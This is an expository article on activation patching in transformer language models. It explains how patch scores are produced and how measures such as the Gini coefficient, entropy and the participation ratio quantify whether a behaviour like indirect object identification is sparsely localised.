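# Are Task Mechanisms in Language Models Sparsely Localised? Measuring the Concentration of Activation-Patching Scores

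## What patch scores are and what sparse localisation claims

Activation patching tests which parts of a neural network contribute to a behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two similar inputs that call for different outputs, copies the internal activity of one part from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this for every part gives each one a patch score. In some language models, a few parts account for most of the total score, and researchers then often call the behaviour sparsely localised, meaning that a small, identifiable set of parts carries it out. Causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis are other names for the same family of experiments.

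Most of the interest in sparse localisation is practical. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, normally changes every weight in the model, which is expensive and can damage unrelated abilities. If a few components carry out a behaviour, a developer could train only those and freeze the rest. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of more than 200 papers around finding the components that cause a behaviour and then intervening on them to improve the model. This approach makes sense only if the components are few and someone can identify them, because otherwise the developer would have to train much of the model or would train the wrong parts.

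### The parts that can be scored

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a number, the logit, which is higher the more likely that token is to come next. In between, the model keeps a long vector of numbers for each position in the text. This vector is the residual stream, and each layer of the model changes it only by adding to it:

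stream after the layer = stream before the layer + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

An attention head moves information between positions. Some of its weights determine which earlier positions it reads from, and others determine what it copies. The MLP block (also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds its own vector in proportion to the response.

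Everything enters the stream by addition, so a researcher can replace one head's contribution with something else. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A "component" is any unit a researcher chooses to patch: a whole layer, a head, an MLP block, a neuron, a learned feature (a direction in the activations that a separately trained network identifies), or a connection between two of these.

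### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", a model should continue with "Mary". The simple rule of choosing the name that appears only once solves the task. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

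Scoring components requires a measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer. The usual choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on the task, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than the alternatives. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that makes names in general more likely. A component can also easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference regardless of the rest of the model, whereas its effect on a probability depends on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

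Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the experiment as three runs:

1. The clean run. The model processes "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", and the researcher saves the activations of the components.
2. The corrupted run. The model processes a near-copy with a different answer, for instance "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a mango to", where "John" is now right.
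3. The patched run. The model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

The patch score is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs that this one replacement closes:

patch score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John", is 4 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises it to 2. The score is (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5 = 0.6. A head scores 0 if patching it leaves the corrupted logit difference unchanged, and 1 if patching it fully restores the clean one. Scores can fall outside this range, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for its version of the formula. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the correct name,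 and these can have negative scores.

Patch scores can overlap, so they are not shares of a whole. If one head passes its result to a second, restoring either may close the same part of the gap, so both get credit for it and the total can exceed 1. Repeating the run for each component becomes slow when there are many, so attribution patching instead estimates all the scores from a few passes.

A high score shows only that a component processes what differs between the two prompts. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" leaves a repeated name in both sentences, so components that only detect repetition may not show up. Changing it to "Peter" leaves no repeated name in the corrupted sentence, so those components can show up. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that the altered input largely defines the task. They point out that when a random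 name is swapped in, the model's task becomes preferring the right name to a random one, rather than naming the indirect object.

### Restoring and corrupting

The three runs above put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Noising, their term for the reverse, puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. A natural score for noising is the share of the gap lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

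Restoring and corrupting activations can give opposite results for the same head, as their toy case shows. Suppose head C promotes "Mary" only when two earlier heads, A and B, both supply the right signal. Restoring A or B alone does nothing because the other is still wrong, so only C gets a score. Corrupting any one of the three breaks the behaviour. A researcher who only restores would therefore report that one head holds the entire score, even though the behaviour depends on all three. If C instead needs just one of the two signals, restoring either A or B is enough, but corrupting only one of them does nothing because the other still supplies what C needs.

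"Sufficient" has a weak meaning here, because the rest of the model still runs during a restoring patch and processes everything the two prompts have in common. A much harder test keeps a set of components, disables all the others, and checks whether the behaviour survives. This test requires a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that someone claims is responsible for a behaviour.

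Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. Roughly, Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before, S-Inhibition Heads use this to make later heads attend less to "John", and Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name. To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of every other head with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

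### Five claims under one name

Somebody who reads a list of patch scores and concludes that the behaviour is sparsely localised may have any of these in mind:

1. Concentration: a few components hold most of the total patch score.
2. Necessity: damaging the top components together breaks the behaviour.
3. Sufficiency: the top components produce the behaviour with the others disabled.
4. Specificity: damaging the top components leaves other behaviours alone.
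5. Stability: the same components come out on top for other prompts that call for the same behaviour.

Measures such as the Gini coefficient and entropy quantify how concentrated the scores are. The other claims are about the model rather than the scores, and each needs its own experiments. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers the evidence for a circuit strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation (switching components off) destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. This list omits specificity, which matters a great deal for fine-tuning.

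**Concentration and necessity.** In GPT-2 small, only a few heads in the final layers have a large direct effect on the IOI logit difference, and three of them, the Name Movers, increase it. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which normally contribute little, compensated. The researchers labelled eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads. They speculate that GPT-2 learned to compensate in this way because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training.

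The opposite case also occurs in the same model. Wang and colleagues found that performance stayed good when they removed any single MLP block except the first, but that the model could not do the task when they removed all eleven later blocks together. Those eleven blocks are necessary as a group, which single-component scores do not show.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed small groups of heads in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Zeroing as few as five heads cut performance on a capability such as arithmetic or writing code by up to 60%, while performance on unrelated tasks held up well. But in preliminary experiments, performance was quite poor when they kept the important heads and zeroed most of the others, so a few heads can be necessary for a capability without being sufficient for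 it.

It is easy to construct a circuit that is sufficient but not necessary. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits in parallel. Either circuit can produce the answer alone, so removing one does not change the answer.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can do IOI with every other connection set to zero, and penalised reusing connections from a set already found. The search produced one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289, with only 96 in common. Each set scored 100%. Deleting the first set left the model at 46% accuracy, about chance for choosing between the two names. So the first set passes tests of both sufficiency and necessity, yet an almost entirely different set also performs the task.

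Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that, in normal operation, several mechanisms with little overlap support the same task. That inference can be questioned, because their search selects connections for success at the task with about 96% of the model's connections zeroed, and a subnetwork that can do IOI under those conditions need not be what the intact model relies on. Even if this objection holds, finding one small sufficient set does not show that it is the only one.

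**Specificity.** A component with a high patch score on one task may also matter for others. The first MLP block of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, as Zhang and Nanda mention when explaining why they disregard high scores in the earliest layers. It would rank near the top for many tasks, so training it to change how the model handles names could disrupt the others. Bair and colleagues also found "universal" attention heads, whose removal damages many tasks at once. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), even IOI and a task about the colours of listed objects, which look quite different, use largely the same heads.

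Comparing the lists for two tasks does not settle the matter either. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text. The heads that mattered most for classifying an object overlapped little with those that mattered most for locating it, but ablating the classification heads still made the models much worse at locating objects.

A score averaged over many prompts can hide differences in what the model does on each prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate IOI circuit for each sentence, using a method that needs no patching, and then groups the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fall into two groups according to the order of the names, so the model uses different circuits for "Mary and John ... John gave" and "John and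 Mary ... John gave". In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the groups depend on the wording of the sentence instead.

Patch scores can be stable without being concentrated. If all 144 heads of GPT-2 small had the same score, and that score didn't change between prompts, the scores would be perfectly stable but as spread out across the heads as possible.

Results also do not carry over from one model to the next. IOI is the best-known example of a localised behaviour, but it is best understood in GPT-2 small. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three other models, each with about a billion parameters, on IOI. The heads that mattered most were those that attend to the previous token in Pythia, S-Inhibition Heads in OLMo, and Name Movers in OLMoE. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that the strongest Name Mover in Gemma-3-4B recovers only 0.27 of the gap, and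 describes IOI in that model as distributed.

### Few of what?

All five claims depend on what one counts as a component. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, and they give its size as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at each token position. Counting each head once gives 26 of 144, or 18%. Both figures are correct, but only the first sounds sparse, and the second is the relevant one for fine-tuning because a head has the same weights at every position. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed intact in the experiments, so the result shows that a fairly small set of heads is enough for most of the task when all the MLP blocks are working.

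Whether a mechanism appears stable also depends on the unit of analysis. Franco and colleagues found the same Name Mover, head 9 of layer 9, in both groups of GPT-2 circuits, but it received markedly different signals from earlier heads in each group. This part of the mechanism is therefore the same for both name orders when the components are heads, but not when they are connections.

Coarse enough components can produce any degree of concentration. For example, if the component is the entire residual stream at the last token after the final layer, patching it gives a score of exactly 1 for any behaviour in any transformer, because the model computes its next-token logits only from that vector.

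## Producing scores that can be compared

Two researchers who patch the same model on the same task can get very different distributions of scores, because each has to choose the components, the corruption, the metric, the direction of the patch and the treatment of token positions. Any of these choices can make the scores look more or less concentrated before anyone computes a Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all components score the same and close to 1 when one component accounts for the whole total.

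### Components

The score of a coarse component, such as a whole layer, does not show how the effect is spread among its parts. Suppose patching any one of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small closes 5% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, and the effects add up. Patching all 12 together then closes 60%. A plot by layer shows a sharp peak, even though the heads in that layer contribute equally.

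Fine components have the opposite problem, because adding components that score zero raises the Gini coefficient. If ten components share the whole score equally and all the others score zero, the coefficient is 1 − 10/N, where N is the number of components. That gives 0.93 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and 0.9997 for its 36,864 MLP neurons.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, described the same behaviour as both diffuse and sparse, depending on the size of the components they scored. They studied how Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, chooses between short-term and long-term options. When they estimated scores for individual heads and neurons, no component held even 1% of the total, and they called the circuit "highly diffuse". When they patched the attention and MLP outputs of whole layers, four of these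 outputs accounted for most of the effect, and they called the circuit sparse. The two experiments also used different prompts and scoring methods, so the choice of components may not explain the whole contrast. The Gini coefficient can still be high for the "diffuse" circuit, because most heads and neurons scored close to zero.

A list of scores should not mix components when one contains the output of another. The residual stream after layer 24, for example, already includes the outputs of all earlier layers. In the same study, the score for restoring the residual stream rose steeply between layers 19 and 24 and then stayed near full recovery. The later layers all score close to 1 because they carry the same restored information. Adding them to a list of heads would make the behaviour look more evenly spread than it is.

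Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. A head's query is compared with the keys to determine where the head attends, and the head copies information from the values. Patching the shared keys or values affects every head in the group, and so does changing the weights that produce them. Someone who plans to train those weights should therefore score whole groups.

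Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each MLP block separately and adding up the scores, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" on GPT-2 XL. Joint patching gave a peak 1.40 times as high for 3 blocks, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. They suggest that joint patching may keep corrupted information from entering between the patched layers, or that the layers together do something that none of them does alone. In either case, the score measures the joint effect of the group, so a peak can't be attributed to the group's central layer alone.

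### Corruption

Early causal tracing experiments corrupted a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key words, the vectors that represent those words at the model's input. The alternative, token replacement, swaps in a similar word, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP scores around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, where earlier work had located factual recall. Token replacement produced no clear peak there. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, depending on how many layers Zhang and Nanda patched together.

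On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave more concentrated scores than noise did.

Token replacement and noise also detect different heads. On indirect object identification (IOI), Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its score was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the metric, token replacement detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, one of the three Name Movers and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads. Noise detected two S-Inhibition Heads, no Name Movers and one Duplicate Token Head.

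Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model because it creates inputs unlike anything in training. In normal IOI sentences, the Name Movers give 58% of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement keeps this pattern but swaps the two names, while noise leaves 26% of the attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. A head can therefore score low under noise because later heads no longer respond normally to its restored output. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement when a suitable substitute exists.

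The scores also depend on which word is replaced. When they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the Name Movers. Almost every combination of method and metric detected all three when they instead changed both names at their first mention.

Ablation needs no second prompt. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros, which removes everything the component contributes, including any constant output that the model needs for every task. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies between prompts. Token replacement removes only what differs between two particular prompts, so it should leave the fewest components with sizeable scores. A lower Gini coefficient under zero ablation than under token replacement may therefore be due to the difference in method rather than to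 the task.

### Metric

Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is −3.5 in the corrupted run and 6.5 in the clean run. Four heads account for the gap by independently adding 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the model chooses only between the two names, the probability of "Mary" is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference. Restoring one head at a time gives these shares of the total score:

| Head adds | Logit difference | Probability | Accuracy |
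|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 52% | 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 31% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Probability is most sensitive to the logit difference around 0.5, so the head that raises the logit difference most gets a disproportionately high score. Accuracy depends only on whether the logit difference rises above zero, and only the first head can raise it that far alone. The accuracy scores therefore have a Gini coefficient of 0.75, the highest possible for four components, although the heads have not changed.

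In the other direction, corrupting any one of the four heads in the clean run leaves a logit difference of at least 2.5, so the model still answers "Mary". Every head scores 0 on accuracy, and the Gini coefficient is undefined because its formula divides by the total score, which is 0.

The metric also had a large effect in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP scores at the subject's last token and at its middle tokens. Under token replacement, the last-token total was 4.33 times the middle-token total when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

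Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In the corrupted IOI runs, GPT-2 small gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so on average no patch could lower it by more than that. One of the two heads known to suppress the right name lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold. The logit difference has no such floor, and it revealed both heads.

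### Direction

Restoring clean activations and corrupting them can give different scores for the same component, as in the toy case of heads A, B and C. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the two directions on prompts that offered Qwen3-4B rewards at different delays. They first estimated the scores from gradients (described below). With the most extreme 1% at each end excluded, the estimates for restoring had a long positive tail up to about 1.2, while those for corrupting stayed within about 0.04 of zero.

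Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, so the narrower range does not by itself mean less concentration. The size of the tail relative to the other scores is more informative. The middle half of the estimates lay within 0.0003 of zero for restoring and within 0.00005 for corrupting. The tail therefore reached about 4,000 times as far from zero as the middle half for restoring, and about 800 times as far for corrupting. By this rough comparison, the estimates for restoring were more concentrated.

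The small estimates for corrupting are poor evidence that corrupting does little. When the researchers actually patched whole-layer outputs in 71 pairs of prompts, corrupting the attention output of layer 24 had an effect of about 0.56, which was 0.39 more than the effect of restoring it. The estimates are also on a different scale. The largest, for the residual stream, were around 500, so they cannot be shares of the gap between two runs.

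The direction of patching also affected which layers had the largest estimates. For the residual stream, these were layers 17 to 22 when restoring and layers 26 to 35 when corrupting, so a developer using the estimates to choose layers to train would choose different ones depending on the direction.

### Token positions

Every component produces an activation at each token position. A researcher can patch all positions together to get one score per component, or patch them separately to get one score for each component at each position. On a 15-token prompt, patching positions separately gives 2,160 scores for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. If most of these are near zero, the Gini coefficient rises, and it rises further with longer prompts.

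The sum of the separate scores may differ from the result of patching all the positions together, because effects at different positions can overlap or cancel. The joint patch is the better match for fine-tuning, just as counting each head once was for the IOI circuit.

Measuring at only one position can make a behaviour look much more localised than it is. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether goals such as cooking dinner for the family were short-term or long-term. At the last token, patching the residual stream had no detectable effect on the logit difference in layers 0 to 19, and layers 20 to 27 accounted for more than 80% of the recovery. But patches in the first 20 layers did have an effect at the words describing the goal, and patches in layers 12 to 26 had an effect at the words of the question. In the first 20 layers, the relevant information was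 at those earlier positions and had not yet reached the last token.

### Estimating scores from gradients

Exact patching is often too slow. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, for which scoring every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs. Attribution patching estimates all the scores for a pair of prompts from two forward passes and one backward pass. For restoring, the steps are:

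1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
3. Work backwards through the corrupted run to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes with each number in each activation.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient, number by number, and add up the results.

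estimated change in metric = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

Suppose a head's activation is (3, 1) in the clean run and (1, 2) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). Subtracting the corrupted activation from the clean one gives (2, −1), so the estimated change is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. If the gap between the two runs is 5, the estimated patch score is 0.24. To estimate the effect of corrupting the head, the researcher takes the gradient in the clean run and reverses the subtraction.

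The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations where this assumption makes an important component look unimportant.

The first is saturated attention. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a tiny change in its query or key barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. But replacing the whole query may move the attention to another token. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention exactly after the replacement and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

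The second problem is cancellation. A component may raise the metric by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the approximation puts the indirect effect at −9.9, an error of 10%, the estimated total is only 0.1. To reduce this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both fixes AtP\*. In Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, it found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives they tried. It did noticeably worse on IOI when they restored activations instead of corrupting them, and they had no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

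Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the two activations. Two methods share this name but measure different things. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a version that moves one head at a time and leaves everything else fixed. With enough steps, this version approaches the exact patching effect, but ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task.

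The version that needs less compute, often called EAP-IG, moves all the activations together. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used it for their estimates. Using more steps does not bring its score closer to the patch score. Suppose the metric is a × b, where a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring a alone in the corrupted run gives 1 × 0 = 0, so a scores 0. Corrupting a alone in the clean run lowers the product from 1 to 0, so a scores 1. EAP-IG gives 0.5, because the gradient for a equals b, which rises from 0 to 1 along with a and averages 0.5. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but it matches neither patching experiment.

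Zhang and Wang's own method keeps the ordinary gradient and adds a correction for curvature:

corrected estimate = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The method needs only the product of H and δ, which one extra backward pass computes. It reduced the typical error for attention heads by 72% to 90% across four models.

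The correction can substantially change a head's estimated effect and rank. In GPT-2 small on IOI, head 11 of layer 4 has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still well short of the true value, and moved the head up to 12th.

The correction can also increase the error. For IOI in Pythia-410M, the average error on the five most important heads was 22% of the range of true scores, and the correction raised it to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. For factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, the error was 52% before correction and still 41% after the five-step version.

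### How approximation errors change the Gini coefficient

Kramár and colleagues tested whether their method ranks components correctly, but did not compare the sizes of the estimated effects with the true ones. An accurate ranking is enough to find important components, but the Gini coefficient depends on the sizes of the effects.

An error that shrinks every score by the same factor does not change the Gini coefficient. Other errors can raise or lower it, depending on which scores they affect. For example, if one head has a true score of 1.0, another has 0.8 and eight have 0.1, the coefficient is 0.50. Underestimating the second head by a factor of 4.4, the size of the error for head 11 of layer 4, lowers the coefficient to 0.44. Underestimating the eight weak heads by the same factor raises it to 0.72. Neither error changes the ranking of the heads, so checking the ranking would not reveal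 the problem.

Errors also vary with the type of component. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured a median error of 4% for attention heads and 45% for the residual stream. For MLP neurons, it was 35% before the activation function and 4% after it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the error was 5% for heads and 46% for the outputs of whole MLP blocks. A difference in Gini between heads and MLP blocks could therefore come partly from the approximation. The error also depends on the corruption. For heads on IOI in GPT-2, the median error was 13% with zero ablation and 5% with activations from another prompt.

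Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the highest-ranked components exactly to remove false positives. This is sensible when the goal is a short list, but it can bias a measure of concentration. If the estimates are too low throughout, correcting only the top scores makes the distribution look more unequal. A check of the top 20 would also have missed head 11 of layer 4. A second test from Kramár and colleagues patches random groups of the remaining components to put an upper limit on the largest effect missed. Thousands of smaller missed effects could fall below that limit and together change the Gini coefficient.

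A better check for this purpose is to patch a random sample from the whole list exactly and compare the Gini coefficients of the exact and estimated scores in that sample. It is often feasible to patch every layer or head exactly. For example, patching all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 pairs of prompts takes about 100,000 short runs.

### What to record

Anyone who wants to compare two Gini coefficients needs the following for each:

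- the exact model version, the type of component and the total number scored, including those with a score of zero;
- the prompt templates, the number of pairs, and which tokens differ between the clean and corrupted prompts;
- the corruption method, with the noise level for Gaussian noise or the set of prompts behind the average for mean ablation;
- the metric and its average value in the clean and corrupted runs, which reveal whether it was close to saturation;
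- whether the patch restored or corrupted activations, and ideally the scores for both;
- which token positions the patch covered, and whether the researcher patched them together, added them up or kept them apart;
- whether the scores are exact or estimated, and for estimates the method, the number of steps and the error on a random sample;
- any threshold below which scores became zero, and whether averaging over prompts came before or after removing minus signs;
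- the raw score of every component on every pair of prompts, which lets others recompute the coefficient with different choices and check it against a noise floor.

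## Computing concentration: Gini, entropy and effective numbers

A concentration measure reduces a list of patch scores to one number. Two lists can have the same value on one measure and very different values on another, so calling a behaviour's scores "concentrated" means little without naming the measure.

### From scores to shares

Most measures work on shares. The usual method is to drop the minus signs and divide each score by the total:

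share of component i = |score of i| / (sum of |score| over all components)

The shares are never negative and add up to 1. A component with a share of 0.3 has 30% of the summed scores, but it does not necessarily account for 30% of the behaviour, because the effects of different components can overlap.

Two invented cases show how the measures differ. Each has ten heads:

- In case A, one head has a share of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each.
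- In case B, five heads have 0.19 each and the other five have 0.01 each.

### The Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve

A Lorenz curve plots the running total of the heads' shares, added from lowest to highest. If all heads have the same share, the curve is a straight diagonal line. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal, and the Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

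In case A, the lowest five heads hold 25% of the total and the lowest nine hold 45%, so the curve climbs slowly and then jumps at the last head. In case B, the lowest five hold only 5%, but the lowest nine hold 81%. The curves cross between the sixth and seventh heads, yet the area under each is the same.

An equivalent formula compares every head with every other head, where N is the number of heads and p stands for a share:

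G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / (2N)

In case A, nine pairs of heads differ by 0.50. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 2 × 9 × 0.50 = 9, and G = 9/20 = 0.45. In case B, 25 pairs differ by 0.18. The sum is 2 × 25 × 0.18 = 9, so G is again 0.45. For comparison, the textbook *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013) gives a coefficient of 0.64 for private wealth in Germany, based on press figures in which the poorer half of the population owned 1% and the richest tenth owned 50%.

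The coefficient can reach at most (N − 1)/N, as *Gini index and angle measure as special cases of a wider family* (2015) notes. This maximum is 0.9 for ten heads and 0.993 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Multiplying by N/(N − 1) rescales the range to 0 to 1 and gives 0.50 for both cases. The correction matters for short lists, such as a dozen layers, but makes little difference for hundreds of heads.

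### Entropy and effective numbers

Suppose someone picks a head at random, with a probability equal to its share. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A head with a share of zero adds nothing to H. H is 0 when one head has the entire total and reaches its maximum, ln N, when all the shares are equal. Dividing by this maximum gives the normalised entropy, H / ln N, which runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it is higher when the scores are more spread out. It is 0.73 for case A and 0.79 for case B.

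The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is easier to interpret. If n heads share the total equally and the others have nothing, e^H equals n. For an unequal list, e^H is the number of equally important heads that would have the same entropy. It is 5.3 for case A and 6.1 for case B.

The participation ratio also gives an effective number of components, but uses squared shares:

participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

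This measure also equals n when n heads have equal shares and the rest have none, and it ranges from 1 to N. It is 1 / (0.3025 + 9 × 0.0025) = 3.1 for case A and 5.5 for case B.

The two effective numbers can differ widely when many components have tiny scores. Suppose one component holds half the total and 10,000 others share the remaining half equally. The participation ratio is 4.0, but e^H is 200. The participation ratio squares the shares, so the tiny ones add almost nothing to it, but together they still add a lot to the entropy. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) gives the same reason for disagreements between the two measures on text embeddings.

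Long lists of patch scores often have such a tail, as did Rios-Sialer and colleagues' estimates for Qwen3-4B. A participation ratio of 4 does not mean that training four components would cover most of the score. In the invented example, the top four account for barely more than half of it.

Studies of neural representations apply the same formulas to the variance of a model's activations along different directions. A participation ratio of 4 then means that the activations vary mainly along about four directions. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the name "participation ratio" for two formulas, one of which squares its input values first. For case A, the squaring version would give 1.2 instead of 3.1.

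### Hoyer sparsity and top shares

Hoyer sparsity converts the participation ratio to a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one component holds everything):

Hoyer = (√N − √participation ratio) / (√N − 1)

For a fixed number of components, it therefore always ranks lists in the same order as the participation ratio. The top-k share is simpler: it is the sum of the k largest shares. Researchers can also count how many of the top components are needed to reach 80% of the summed score. This count comes from adding up separate scores, so removing those components together may not remove 80% of the behaviour.

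The table gives every measure for both cases, and again after adding 90 heads that score zero.

| Measure | A | B | A + 90 zeros | B + 90 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Effective number (e^H) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.1 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
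| Top-1 share | 55% | 19% | 55% | 19% |
| Top-5 share | 75% | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| Heads holding 80% | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The original cases have the same Gini coefficient. Case A is more concentrated by entropy, participation ratio, Hoyer sparsity and top-1 share, but case B is more concentrated by top-5 share and by the number of heads that hold 80% of the score. All of these results are correct. A developer who can train only one head would prefer case A, where the top head holds 55% of the score, and one who can train five would prefer case B.

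The measures can disagree because the Lorenz curves cross. When two lists of the same length have curves that don't cross, repeatedly moving some score from a higher-scoring head to a lower-scoring one can turn the more unequal list into the other. Any measure that falls with every such move therefore ranks the two lists the same way. Plotting the curves shows whether the choice of measure can affect the ranking.

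### What a sparsity measure should do

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six requirements, four of which come from early work on inequality of wealth. Applied to heads, the requirements are:

- **Robin Hood:** moving some score from a higher head to a lower one, without making the higher one the lower, reduces sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying all scores by the same positive number changes nothing.
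- **Rising Tide:** adding the same amount to every score reduces sparsity, unless all the scores were already equal.
- **Cloning:** combining the list with an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one head's score is large enough, raising it further increases sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding heads that score zero increases sparsity.

The Gini coefficient was the only one of the fifteen measures to meet all six requirements. The pairwise formula shows why it meets the first four. A Robin Hood transfer narrows the gap between two heads, and the changes in their gaps with other heads can't offset this. Scaling multiplies the gaps and the total by the same factor. A rising tide leaves every gap unchanged but raises the total. Cloning doubles the number of heads and the total score, which quadruples the denominator, but it also quadruples the sum of the gaps. Hurley and Rickard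 prove that Robin Hood and Scaling together imply the fifth requirement, Bill Gates, and that those two plus Cloning imply the sixth, Babies.

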